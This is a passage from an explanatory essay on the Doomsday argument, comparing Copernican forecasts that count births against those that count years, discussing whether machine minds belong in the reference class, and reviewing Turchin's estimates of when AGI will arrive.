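Bostrom tries to construct such a case with aliens. If there were a million species like ours, we would not know our place among all observers, and might accept that every place was equally likely. If we then learned that humans were alone, we would be about the 60 billionth observer, and the Doomsday argument would seem to follow. But we would have known all along that we were about the 60 billionth human. A sceptic could therefore be neutral about our species' place among the others without being neutral about our place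 within it. Bostrom concludes that this attempt fails and that people who do not already find the probabilities compelling are free to reject them.

### From births to years

The usual source for the number of births is the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a research organisation in Washington. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives a total of 117 billion up to 2022. No records exist for most of that time, so PRB assumes population sizes at a few dates, steady growth between them, and a birth rate for each period. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, kept up to date) puts births in 2025 at 132 million, so the four years since PRB's total add only about half a billion.

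With these numbers, Gott's rule gives a median of another 117 billion births, which would take about 890 years at the present rate. The 95% interval is 23 to about 35,000 years. The next century would bring 13.2 billion births, so the chance of an end in that time is 13.2/(117 + 13.2), or 10%.

Counting in years gave a median of 200,000 years, about 225 times as long as the median from counting births. The ratio comes from the growth in annual births. The 117 billion births over 200,000 years average 585,000 a year, and about 225 times as many people are now born each year.

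Bostrom and Simpson get similar results using older figures. Bostrom assumes 60 billion births so far and finds a 75% chance that humanity will end within 1,200 years if the population levels out at 12 billion and people live to 80. With PRB's total, that would become about 2,300 years. Simpson assumes 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year, which gives a median of about 700 years remaining and a 13% chance that humanity will end during the 21st century. The 13% allows for his count of past births being up to three times too high or too low. Without that allowance, his figures would give about 10.5%. If we knew the true count was a third of his, the chance would be about 26%.

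### The case for each unit

Ten per cent and 0.05% can't both be the chance of the same event, so we have to choose between counting births and counting years. Bostrom thinks we need to count births, because the human population has grown and most people have therefore lived late in the history of the species so far. On PRB's figures, about 92% of all births took place in the last 10,000 years, so a random human probably lived in that period even though it covers only 5% of the time since the species began.

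Counting years works better for Gott's tests than for humanity because he was outside the things he was forecasting. The Broadway shows would have been running whether or not he telephoned the theatres. But we each observe humanity from within our own lives, and more lives fall in crowded centuries. If humanity ended now, we would be among the last 7% of people ever born, which is not very remarkable, but an eighty-year life would fall within the last 0.04% of the species' time.

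The case for counting years is that many dangers depend on how much time passes, not on how many babies are born. If we read Gott's rule as a statement about risk, as Caves does, the chance that the next birth is the last is one divided by the number of births so far. The yearly risk therefore rises and falls with the birth rate. It is about 1 in 890 now, compared with about 1 in 49,000 in 50,000 BCE, when PRB's figures imply 160,000 births a year. If we count years instead, the yearly risk falls over the same period, from 1 in 140,000 to 1 in 192,000.

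The chance of an asteroid impact doesn't depend on how many people are alive, but nuclear weapons and engineered diseases exist because a large and technically advanced population produced them. A present risk of 1 in 890 is about a hundred times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' one-in-ten bound on natural risk, so anyone who accepts the 1 in 890 figure must attribute nearly all of that risk to dangers people have created. Births are the better unit if we are random humans, as SSA assumes. Someone who rejects SSA and only wants to estimate how risk changes over time has little reason to expect it to follow the number of births.

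### Fewer births and longer lives

The figure of 890 years assumes that births continue at 132 million a year. The New Daily (2024) reports a United Nations projection of 109 million a year by the end of the century. That decline hardly affects the chance of an end within a century, which would be a little under 10%. The median is much more sensitive because it depends on birth rates many centuries from now.

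Births may fall faster than the United Nations expects. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is likely already below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population stable (paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). According to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), they project that the world's population will peak in 2056, about three decades before the United Nations' date.

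Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, estimate that if fertility never recovered, only about 26 billion more births would follow the 120 billion they count so far. Gott's rule gives an 18% chance (26/146) that the final total will be 146 billion or less. The other 82% is assigned to larger totals, which births would never reach in this scenario, so the median has no date.

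The same study includes scenarios in which fertility returns to replacement level and people live to 100 on average. If the recovery begins in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion, with 80 million births a year, and the next 117 billion births take roughly 1,400 years. If it begins in 2175, the population could settle at between 2 and 4 billion, and the same number of births takes roughly 2,500 to 5,000 years. A population that shrank until it had only a million births a year and then held steady would need around 90,000 years. Spears and colleagues present these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. The number of births in the Doomsday argument's forecast is the same in every scenario, but the time they take varies by a factor of more than sixty.

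Longer lives have the same effect. If 8.2 billion people lived for 10,000 years each, there would be 820,000 births a year, and 117 billion births would take over 140,000 years. Simpson calls this the one optimistic interpretation of the argument, but points out that this interpretation fails if the reference class consists of moments in observers' lives, because longer lives contain more moments.

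Counting moments also shortens the present forecast. PRB estimates that life expectancy at birth was only about ten years for most of human history, so past births added far fewer years of life on average than births do today. PRB's population figures imply that humans have lived about 2 trillion years in total, and we now add 8.2 billion every year. On this count, if the population stays at its present size, the median time remaining is about 250 years and the chance of an end within a century is 29%.

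### Moving the start

PRB (2020) started from two people in 50,000 BCE and counted 108.8 billion births up to 2019. After archaeological discoveries pointed to an earlier origin for modern *Homo sapiens*, the demographer Dudley Poston extended PRB's calculation back to 190,000 BCE. In PRB's revised article, Kaneda and Haub (2021) report that this added about 8 billion births, an increase of only 7%, although it made the estimated age of the species almost four times as large.

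Early millennia add few births because few people were alive to have children. PRB assumes 80 births a year for every 1,000 people, so the 8 billion births over those 140,000 years imply an average population of about 700,000, who would have had 56,000 babies a year. At the present rate, the same number of births takes only sixty years.

| Start point | Births up to 2022 | Median remainder at 132 million births a year | Chance of an end within 100 years, counting births | The same chance, counting years |
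|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 BCE | 117 billion | 890 years | 10% | 0.05% |
| 50,000 BCE | 109 billion | 830 years | 11% | 0.2% |
| 8000 BCE, around the start of farming | 108 billion | 820 years | 11% | 1% |
| 1 CE | 62 billion | 470 years | 18% | 5% |
| 1750 | 19 billion | 150 years | 40% | 27% |
| 1950 | 9 billion | 70 years | 59% | 57% |

When we count births, the choice of start date makes almost no difference as long as the start is before farming. Moving the start from 190,000 BCE to 8000 BCE raises the chance by less than a percentage point, while the same move multiplies the chance by about twenty when we count years. Counting births doesn't lower the chance for recent starts. Births have been fairly steady since 1950, so a 1950 start gives nearly the same chance in either unit, and a 1750 start gives a higher chance in births than in years.

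Simpson illustrates the danger of counting from recent landmarks, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, by ranking people by how far north they were born instead of by birth date. A man from Scotland can use the number of people born south of him to estimate how many were born north of him, but he would be foolish to count only from a landmark chosen because it was nearby. In history, we also cannot see the future landmarks that would make our position look late.

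PRB's revised total may be about 10 billion too low. The 2020 version lists 1.1 billion births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, assuming the population grew from two people to 5 million. The revised table starts that period with 2 million people but keeps the 1.1 billion births. Steady growth from 2 million to 5 million at PRB's birth rate would give 11 billion. Correcting this would only lower the chance of an end within a century from 10.1% to 9.4%.

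### Neanderthals, earlier *Homo* and infants

Leslie thinks we may draw the boundary of humanity wherever we like, as long as we then ask about the group inside it. If we want to know how many red balls are in an urn, we can decide whether dark pink counts as red, and the decision only changes the question. On this view, we could include the Neanderthals and ask how many humans and Neanderthals there will ever have been.

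If the Neanderthal population averaged 100,000 over 550,000 years, with PRB's prehistoric birth rate, counting Neanderthals would add 4.4 billion births and lower the chance of an end within a century to 9.8%. Five times as many Neanderthals would lower it only to about 9%.

Earlier species of *Homo* could matter more because they existed for so long. PRB dates the first of them to between 2 million and 1.5 million BCE. If an average of 100,000 were alive at any time over the 1.8 million years before *Homo sapiens*, they would add 14 billion births, and the chance would be 9%. If the average were a million, they would add 144 billion, more than all *Homo sapiens* births so far, and the chance would fall to just under 5%. These populations are assumptions, and a birth rate below the 80 per 1,000 used here would add fewer births.

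The estimates for the genus and the species therefore differ less when we count births. If we count years, going back 2 million years instead of 200,000 divides the chance of an end by ten. If we count births, it lowers the chance by about 10% with the smaller population and by about half with the larger one.

Excluding people who died in infancy would push the estimate the other way. PRB's 117 billion includes babies who died within days, and PRB suggests that at least half of babies may have died in infancy in the earliest days of modern humans. If half of those born before 1 CE died too young to count as observers, the total falls to about 90 billion and the chance of an end within a century rises to 13%. Excluding these deaths therefore changes the result more than counting Neanderthals as human does, at least on the populations assumed here.

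Counting births thus makes the forecast depend much less on when the species began than Gott's estimate did, and more on how many children people will have in future and whether a short life should count as much as a long one. A new skull that doubled the age of *Homo sapiens* would halve the chance of an end within a century if we count years, but if we count births, it would lower that chance only from 10% to about 9%, assuming the early population that PRB's figures imply.

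## What counts as the end when humanity may have machine descendants

Counting births gives about a 10% chance that human births will have stopped a century from now, but it doesn't identify the cause. A disaster might kill everyone, people might alter themselves until nobody would call them human, or they might leave the world to machines they had built. Which of these counts as the end depends on how we define humanity. That definition can also change the estimate, because the reference class might include machines that observe the world.

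### Dying out and turning into something else

Palaeontologists distinguish the extinction of a lineage from its transformation. A lineage goes extinct when its last members die without descendants. If its members instead evolve so far that the later ones need a new name, the old species has disappeared but the lineage continues, which palaeontologists call pseudoextinction. IPBES's *extinction*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, doesn't make this distinction. It defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died, which is also true of a species that evolved into another one long ago.

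In *A grim reckoning*, Gott warns that we could meet the same fate as extinct species such as *Homo erectus*, which he also calls our ancestor. If it was, part of its lineage is still alive, and sharing its fate might mean having descendants who belong to another species. The Neanderthals, his next example, also left some of their DNA in many people living today.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, classifies extinctions by what comes after them. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. In final extinction, we also leave no successors. In normative extinction, we leave successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres counts at least six types, but these three cover the outcomes that matter here.

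| Outcome | Does *Homo sapiens* end? | Torres's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing succeeds us | Yes | Terminal and final |
| People change gradually into another species | Yes | Terminal, not final |
| Machines replace people | Yes | Terminal, not final; also normative if the machines lack something essential |
| People live on among far more numerous machines | No | None |
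| Every observer is lost, though unconscious machines keep running | Yes | Terminal, and normative for anyone who thinks successors must be conscious |

Torres does not count a machine killing everyone as final extinction, because the machine would itself be a successor. If the machine then only made paperclips, the outcome would be normative extinction.

Gott ends a span when either the thing itself or its last observer is gone, so the span of *Homo sapiens* would end with the last human, even if machine observers survived. The span of intelligent life descended from us would continue if machines replaced humans, provided the machines were observers. If observing requires consciousness and the machines had none, that span would also end with the last human.

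Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that two people who both oppose human extinction may want opposite outcomes, since one may want to preserve *Homo sapiens* while the other would be happy to see a superior species replace it. Two people who accept the same Copernican percentage can differ just as much about what they expect to happen.

### Gott's question about machines

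Gott expects some people to say that our age is special because space travel, genetic engineering and computers could lead us to create new intelligent species, some of them machines, and so improve our chances of survival. He thinks this may raise false hopes.

Gott can easily explain why we live among so many discoveries. People make discoveries, and most people live when the population is high, so most people should expect to see many. But he finds it very unlikely that you would be born in the same century as a discovery that guaranteed your "intelligent lineage" a billion-year future, because you would more probably be one of the intelligent observers living in the billion years after it. Anyone who believes in such a discovery must therefore ask, in Gott's words, "why am I not already one of its products?" By products he means intelligent machines and genetically engineered people.

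Gott gives no figure for how unlikely this is, but under his rule a lineage 200,000 years old has a chance of 200,000/1,000,200,000, or about 1 in 5,000, of lasting at least another billion years. If we count observers instead, and assume that they keep appearing at today's rate of 132 million births a year for that billion years, a randomly chosen observer has about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of being among the first 117 billion.

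Living in one particular century is weaker evidence for a short future than Gott's wording suggests. If the lineage lasts a billion years, the chance of living in any given century is 1 in 10 million. If it lasts only 400,000 years, the chance is 1 in 4,000. Only the ratio of these chances matters, and it favours the shorter future by a factor of 2,500. Someone who was already 99.99% sure of the billion-year future could accept this and still think it four times as likely as the shorter one.

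Gott's question is puzzling only if the reader could have been a machine. This premise is easy to miss because Gott describes a future containing intelligent observers without discussing whether machines are observers of the relevant kind. In Bostrom's example of the two rooms, a man learns something from finding himself in Room 1 if Room 2 might hold another man, but nothing if it would hold a rock. Likewise, being human is evidence against a future full of machines if they belong to our reference class, but otherwise it is what we should expect however many machines there will be.

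The phrase "intelligent lineage" also affects the start point. If our lineage would continue after we turned into machines, it also continued when *Homo erectus* turned into *Homo sapiens*, and we should count from further back. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, 2.8 million years ago, raises the chance of another billion years to about 1 in 360. Counting from the start of life, at least 3.5 billion years ago, raises it to 78%. Gott could reply that the lineage starts with the first of our ancestors who could reason abstractly. Machines would then belong to it because they are intelligent, not merely because they descend from us.

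### One future in two reference classes

Suppose we know that there will be 200 billion humans in all. We think it equally likely that there will be no machine minds or 199.8 trillion of them, which would bring the total to 200 trillion observers. How should knowing that we are human change these odds?

| | No machine minds | Many machine minds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, past and future | 200 billion | 200 billion |
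| All observers | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
| Probability beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being a given human, if the class is humans | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 billion |
| Probability afterwards, if the class is humans | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being a given human, if the class includes machines | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Probability afterwards, if the class includes machines | 99.9% | 0.1% |

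If the reference class is biological humans, our evidence is equally likely in both futures and the odds stay even. If the class also includes machines, our evidence is a thousand times likelier in the future without them, and the odds against the future with machines become 1,000 to 1. Both futures contain the same number of humans, so this shift is not evidence about how soon our species will end.

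We have asked twice whether there will be trillions of machine minds, and got probabilities of 50% and 0.1%. Someone who accepts SSA has to choose between them. Leslie defends flexible boundaries by saying that moving one only changes the question, but that defence doesn't help here because the question was the same both times.

The example doesn't depend on our place in the order of births either. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows that birth order matters to the Doomsday argument only because it puts us in a group whose size we know, and that any other group of known size would do. Neal imagines someone who is sure that there will never be more than a trillion humans but thinks that Jupiter may have intelligent life, in which case there would be 10,000 trillion intelligent beings there. If the reference class is all intelligent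 observers, the fact that this person is human shifts the odds against life on Jupiter by a factor of 10,000, without any observation of the planet. Neal finds this presumptuous. Someone who rejects the argument about Jupiter but accepts the one about future machines needs a reason to treat them differently, and it doesn't seem enough that the machines would come later.

We can also test the wide class by imagining the choice made many times. Suppose machines follow humans in 500 of 1,000 separate histories like ours, each containing 200 billion humans. Half of all humans then live in histories with machines, so if every human bet at 1,000 to 1 against the machines, half would lose. A defender of the wide class can answer that we have no evidence of these other histories. If we knew they existed, their observers would belong to the class too, and SSA would also give even odds. Neal similarly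 argues that the ordinary Doomsday argument produces no shift if we know that there are many intelligent species and how their total populations vary, but does produce one if we are unsure whether such species typically last.

Accepting SIA as well as SSA removes the disagreement, because SIA cancels the shift in the wide class, as it does with the urns, and the narrow class has no shift to cancel. Neal proves the general result. Let c be the number of observers in the class under some hypothesis, and d the number whose evidence matches yours. SSA multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by d/c and SIA multiplies it by c, so together they multiply it by d. The choice of class therefore doesn't matter, as long as the class contains everyone who could have observed what you have. Anyone who rejects SIA, as Bostrom does, still has to decide whether the class includes machines.

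### An end that need not be a disaster

The narrow class gives no information about machines, but we can still use it with Gott's rule to forecast when the last human birth will occur, whatever causes births to end. In the example, this is a little over 600 years from now in both futures, if births continue at the present rate. Machines may be thriving by then in one future, while the other might have no thinking beings left.

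People might also welcome the change or barely notice it. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicts machines that reason like humans and then surpass them. He writes that, depending on your point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. The narrow count ends either way if biological births stop. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligence that kills no one but persuades everyone not to have children, so our species dies out over 120 years. Torres considers this unlikely but not impossible.

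Torres distinguishes between Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. A Copernican estimate for biological humans concerns only when that state begins. Even if the 10% chance for the next century were correct, it would cover people changing or choosing not to have children as well as people dying in a disaster. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, we would need to know what share of the 10% involves disaster, and we cannot infer that from our position among human births. The distinction also affects Gott's recommendation of a colony on Mars as insurance against catastrophe, which makes sense for an asteroid but would not prevent a transition that the colonists also wanted to make.

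If the reference class includes machines, the forecast is about the last observer of either kind. That is closer to what most people mean by doom, but how soon it comes depends on how quickly machine minds appear. If there have been no machine observers so far, Gott's rule gives an even chance that there will be fewer than another 117 billion observers. That is about 890 years of human births at the present rate. If people also made 10 billion machine minds a year, the same number would take less than twelve years, and at a trillion a year it would take about six weeks. The rule therefore gives an even chance that either machine minds never become very numerous or the last observer appears soon after they do.

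The reference class and the endpoint have to match. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* derives the argument from SSA using what he calls the universal reference class, which contains all observers. Elsewhere, as Torres notes, Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include intelligent machines built on Earth. Someone who adopts both must count future machines in humanity's total. The 10% calculated from human births leaves those machines out, so it can't be used as the chance that humanity in this broad sense will end.

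### Brain implants and posthumans

Altered humans are harder to classify than machines because the changes can come one at a time. People with cochlear implants already have electronics sending signals along a nerve, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them as observers. The Nation lists a July 2026 article by the philosopher Émile Torres titled *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*. If people merge with machines gradually, no particular birth will be the last human one, and the date of humanity's end will depend on where we draw the boundary.

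Neal considers someone who thinks it equally likely that there will be 100 billion humans, because we destroy ourselves soon, and 100 trillion, because we colonise the galaxy. The Doomsday argument lowers the probability of colonisation from 50% to 0.1%. But suppose our descendants would colonise the galaxy only after they started implanting computers in their brains, and we exclude such people from the reference class. If we then expect about 100 billion unaltered humans in either case, the probability of colonisation stays at 50%.

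Neal finds it ridiculous that an ethical judgement about who counts as human should change our belief about whether our descendants will reach other stars. He makes the same complaint about including the great apes in the reference class only if they can learn language, because research on ape language would then become relevant to the chance of colonising the galaxy.

One possible defence is that whether apes or machines can observe is a fact about them, and facts we did not expect to matter sometimes do. This defence is harder to apply to a brain implant. We could know everything about how the implant works and what it is like to have one, and still disagree about whether its owner belongs in the reference class. The forecast would then change even though our beliefs about the world had not.

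Bostrom is unsure whether posthumans belong to the reference class, which is reasonable, but the argument's result depends on the answer. The argument greatly lowers the probability of a long and populous posthuman future if the class includes posthumans, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

### Which machines would be observers

Consciousness is the most natural test for membership in the reference class, since it explains why rocks don't belong. It makes little sense to ask why we are not something that has no experiences, though we might reasonably ask why we are not some other conscious being. Torres describes a world exactly like ours except that the people experience nothing, and compares those people to rocks. Machines that experience nothing could therefore fill the galaxy without making our position surprising.

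This test has an odd consequence if we don't know whether the machines will be conscious. Suppose we give a 50% chance to a future without machine minds, 25% to one with 199.8 trillion conscious machines, and 25% to one with the same number of unconscious machines, again with 200 billion humans in each. If the reference class is all conscious observers, learning that we are human divides the weight of the conscious-machine future by a thousand and leaves the other two weights unchanged. The future without machines then has a 67% chance, the one with unconscious machines 33%, and the one with conscious machines 0.03%. The chance of a future full of machines has fallen only from 50% to 33%, but we have become almost certain, without examining any machines, that if they come, they will be unconscious.

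Another test is the ability to consider the question, as in Gott's definition of an intelligent species. A machine could do this without being conscious, so this test might include machines that the first test excludes, and it might exclude infants, whose births we counted in the previous section. Existing language models already qualify if producing a correct version of the calculation is enough. If the machine must also wonder about the answer, we again have to ask whether it is conscious.

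We could narrow this second test to those who don't yet know whether machines will replace humans. Machines living after the change would know how it turned out, so they would not be in our position and would be excluded for a reason unrelated to biology. However, the man in Room 1 also knows which room he is in, and Bostrom still includes the man in Room 2. Accepting the narrower test means rejecting Bostrom's reasoning generally, not just for machines.

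Descent from humans is a better test of whether humanity has continued than of which beings we might have been. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres quotes a definition by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Under this definition, a superintelligence that killed every living person, more than eight billion in all, would not have caused human extinction if it counted as our descendant and had the required moral status.

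The beings on Jupiter show why this is a separate matter from the reference class, since they would be observers but not our descendants. Someone could also regard an unconscious machine as humanity's heir and still leave it out of the class because it isn't an observer. If we found conscious machines built by another species, we might include them among the observers we could have been without thinking that they would prolong our species' history.

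One argument for including conscious machines in the reference class is that humans and machines with the same information should be able to agree. Suppose there will be 200 billion humans, and either a million or a billion conscious machines, with even odds. A human who counts only humans keeps the odds even. One of the first thousand machines, counting only machines, concludes that the smaller number is a thousand times likelier. They could share everything they know and still disagree. If both count humans and machines together, the totals are 200.001 billion and 201 billion, and both find the odds almost exactly even. Accepting SIA would also avoid the disagreement.

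If we count machines as observers, we still have to decide how to count them. A company can run many copies of one program, and the copies may share memories or exchange messages constantly. The 200 trillion in the example assumes separate minds. Neal asks why the unit shouldn't be an intellectual community instead of an individual, since people have discussed the Doomsday argument so widely. Many such communities existed in the past, only one exists now, and there would be many again if civilisation collapsed. A civilisation spread across the galaxy would probably stay in contact and so remain a single community, which means the argument would favour colonisation. Neal offers this as a reason to distrust the argument. For machines, the choice of unit is also a practical difficulty, because a connected network of a trillion copies might be one observer or a trillion.

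Counting moments of experience avoids having to separate the copies, but we then need to know how to measure a moment. Torres describes a hypothetical superintelligence that processes information millions of times faster than a human brain. If machines each had a million years of experience per calendar year, 8,200 of them would add as much experience as the 8.2 billion people now alive. If we measured experience in calendar time instead, they would add only as much as 8,200 people.

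## Estimating the arrival of AI from the age of AI research

Gott's rule can forecast the arrival of thinking machines just as it can forecast the Dow's next record fall. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, tried this in 2015 in *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He estimated the arrival of "strong AI", an older name for roughly what people now call AGI. Turchin thought creating it was such an unusual task that we had too little information for an ordinary forecast, which made Gott's method reasonable. His two estimates had medians sixty years apart.

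### Years since 1950

Turchin counts AI research from 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think. The field was 65 years old when Turchin wrote in 2015. If 2015 was a random moment between the start of the research and the creation of AI, there was an even chance that AI would arrive within another 65 years, which gives a median of 2080.

Turchin adds that AI has a 95% chance of arriving within the next 1,300 years. There is a 95% chance that at least a twentieth of the wait has passed, in which case the whole wait lasts at most 20 × 65, or 1,300, years. But 65 of those years were already over, so the figure should be 1,235 years, ending in 3250. The error makes little difference to such a wide forecast. Turchin calls the result vague and thinks few people would dispute it.

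### Papers instead of years

The second estimate counts publications, much as the Doomsday argument counts births. Turchin quotes figures showing that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. He concludes that AI research doubles every five to ten years, and uses five because of the recent boom in neural networks.

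Suppose researchers have published N papers so far and their output has always doubled every five years. The running total then doubles every five years too, so they will publish the next N papers in five years. Gott's rule gives an even chance that AI arrives within those N papers, so the median arrival date is 2020.

The chance reaches 95% when the running total reaches 20N, because the papers published by 2015 then make up a twentieth of it. That takes log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings, which is about 22 years, or until about 2037. Turchin gives 15 to 20 years and concludes that AI will almost certainly exist before 2035. But fifteen years is three doublings, which gives an 87.5% chance, and twenty years is four, which gives 94%.

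More generally, the running total of papers after t years is 2^(t/5) times what it is now, so the chance that AI has arrived by then is 1 − 2^(−t/5). This formula doesn't include the start date, because half of all papers are less than five years old and the few from the 1950s barely affect the total. The forecast depends instead on the doubling time. Growth of 50% every five years means a doubling every eight and a half years. If growth had always been that slow, the median would be 2024 and the 95% date would be 2052.

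The estimate also assumes growth continues. If researchers had kept publishing at their 2015 rate, the median would have moved only to 2022, but the 95% date would have moved to 2152. One reader of the post thought growth was already slowing, and plotted the yearly number of papers mentioning "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Another wondered whether researchers had merely switched terms, and asked what the graphs for "deep learning" and "neural nets" would look like.

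A third reader objected that there were more publications, but on less revolutionary things. This objection is more serious because it suggests that a paper may be the wrong unit. If every doubling of the literature brings AI closer by the same amount, we should count doublings instead. At one doubling every five years, there had been thirteen since 1950, so the median estimate is thirteen more. Those would take 65 years, which gives 2080 again.

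Turchin notes that his shorter forecast agrees with others, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029, the writer Vernor Vinge's 2030 and projections of when computers will match the brain. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Kurzweil and the projections of computing power also extrapolate exponential growth. They would fail along with Turchin's estimate if the growth stopped or did not lead to AI.

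### Five start dates in 2026

Turchin's starting date of 1950 is one of several possible choices. Another is 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave the field its name. In a reply to his readers, Turchin also considers counting from about 2000, on the assumption that computers had by then become powerful enough for AI. Later options include 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

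| Start of the wait | Age in 2026 | Median | 95% date | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, Turing's paper | 76 years | 2102 | 3470 | 12% |
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 70 years | 2096 | 3356 | 12.5% |
| 2000, powerful computers | 26 years | 2052 | 2520 | 28% |
| 2012, image-recognition contest | 14 years | 2040 | 2292 | 42% |
| 2017, transformer | 9 years | 2035 | 2197 | 53% |

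The estimate is about the same whether we count from 1950 or 1956, but the later dates change it a lot, and each depends on an assumption about AI. Counting from 2000 assumes that computers were powerful enough for AI by then. Turchin admits that this is more circular than his main argument, since we can't know in advance how much computing power AI needs. Counting from 2017 assumes that the transformer was the last major idea required, or at least that we can't use earlier research to estimate how long the rest will take.

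In the past, counting from the latest breakthrough would have produced bad estimates. In 1960, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop would have given a median estimate of 1964. In 1990, counting from the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, would have given 1994. In 2000, counting from Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion would have given 2003. The transformer may be different, but the evidence for that would have to come from what transformers can do, not from how recent they are.

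### A median that moves away

If the start date is fixed, the median is always as far in the future as the start is in the past, so each year without AGI moves the median two years later. With a 1950 start, an estimate made in 1960 gave a median of 1970, one made in 2000 gave 2050, and one made in 2015, when Turchin wrote, gave 2080. Eleven years later, the median is 2102.

The successive forecasts are consistent with one another, as they were for the geyser, but a median that keeps moving later is a poor guide to when to expect the event. With a 1950 start, if AGI arrives in 2030, every median calculated before 1990 will have been too early and every one calculated since too late.

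Counting papers gives a median arrival date that recedes more slowly. If the total number of papers doubles every five years, the median is always five years away, so repeating the calculation in 2026 gives 2031. The chance of arrival is 13% each year, however long we have waited.

If we measure the age of AI research in years, the yearly chance of AGI falls with each year that passes without it. A forum estimate from 2018 started from 1956, 62 years earlier, and correctly applied Gott's rule to get a 50% chance of AGI in the next 62 years. It then divided 50% by 62 to get a yearly chance of 0.81%, but the rule does not spread the 50% evenly. The chance for the first year is 1/(62 + 1), or about 1.6%, which is about twice as high. If that year passes without AGI, the chance for the next is 1/64, then 1/65, and so on, falling to 0.81% (1/124) only in the last of the 62 years. Gott's rule fixes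 this whole sequence once we have chosen a start, whereas Davidson's model of AGI timelines also lets the forecaster choose how likely success was at the outset.

### How else the wait could end

Turchin lists three assumptions behind his shorter estimate: AI is possible, the exponential growth of research will continue, and he has applied the Copernican principle correctly. One reply suggests dropping the first two and concluding instead that there is a 95% chance that exponential growth in human AI research will have stopped by 2035. Growth might stop because researchers build a superhuman AI, find that AI is impossible, become interested in something else or run out of resources. Turchin added human extinction as another possible cause.

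This is a better description of what the rule forecasts, and it lowers the chance of AI. Suppose someone in 2015 thought there was a one-in-five chance that the research would end without success, whenever it ended. If they counted years from 1950, the chance of AI would be 40% by 2080 and would not reach 50% until 2123. If they counted papers instead, it would be 40% by 2020 and reach 50% in 2022. The adjustment has a much larger effect on the slower forecast, because 50% is then closer to the maximum of 80%.

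Another reader doubted that the method works for something that doesn't exist yet. He asked whether we would really expect a 75% chance that someone will solve the problems of the EmDrive by 2057, or that we will have seasteading by 2117. The EmDrive is a proposed spacecraft engine that would produce thrust without expelling any fuel, and seasteading is building permanent settlements at sea. Turchin answered that the method should work where people are clearly trying to create something physically possible, and that the EmDrive might prove impossible. So we need separate evidence that AI is possible before we use the age of the field to estimate when it will arrive.

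A similar objection to the 2018 estimate was that its method would give about the same answer for any future event that ends a span begun in the last century. Astronomers first listened for radio signals from other civilisations in 1960. Counting from then, the median date for hearing one is 2092, four years before the median date for AGI counted from 1956. Yet progress in AI since 2012 seems to be evidence about AGI, and there has been nothing comparable in the search for aliens. The date 2092 is the right answer for someone who knows only the two starting dates, but anyone making a forecast about AI knows more than that.

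The rule also gives awkward results when we compare familiar institutions. One reader of Turchin's post used it to list the dates by which various institutions had a 75% chance of being gone, including 2069 for Google, 2135 for Microsoft, 2732 for the United States and 4862 for Britain. Another reader saw no reason to expect Microsoft to outlast Google, or Britain to outlast the United States. The date for Britain appears to be based on a start at the Norman Conquest in 1066. Starting from the union of England and Scotland in 1707 would make it 2939.

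### Who is at a random point

One of Turchin's two objections to his own use of the principle is that he could not have applied Gott's argument before it became known in 1993, so he was not at a random moment in a span that began in 1950. If we count only the time since 1993, the median arrival date was 2037 when he wrote and is 2059 now. However, Gott's publication date has nothing to do with how long AI takes to build.

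His other objection is that he doesn't do AI research, so he was not one of the people whose growing numbers moved his median from 2080 to 2020. An AI researcher could say that most people who ever work in a growing field work in it late. An outsider needs another reason to assume he is at a random point in the literature, perhaps that public interest in AI grows along with the research. But people also become interested because of a recent success, so, like Gott's wedding guest, they don't arrive at a random time. Turchin later tried to choose a more suitable reference class, the people who discuss such arguments.

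We could still use the count of papers without assuming that anyone is a random researcher. The chance that the next paper completes AI would then be one divided by the number of papers so far, as with births on Caves's reading. This is a claim about how research works, and we could test it against the history of other inventions.

### Which AI we are waiting for

With a start in 1950, Gott's rule gives a median of 2102 however we define AGI. Forecasters who use other methods give very different dates for different definitions. Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, has two questions on the subject.

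Anthony (2020) asks the easier question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. An earlier wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, sets four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. A single system must pass a Turing test, score 90% on a test of common sense in reading, do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. Its developers must use fewer than ten SAT exams to train it. A model trained on much of the internet might fail that condition no matter how good it was at mathematics.

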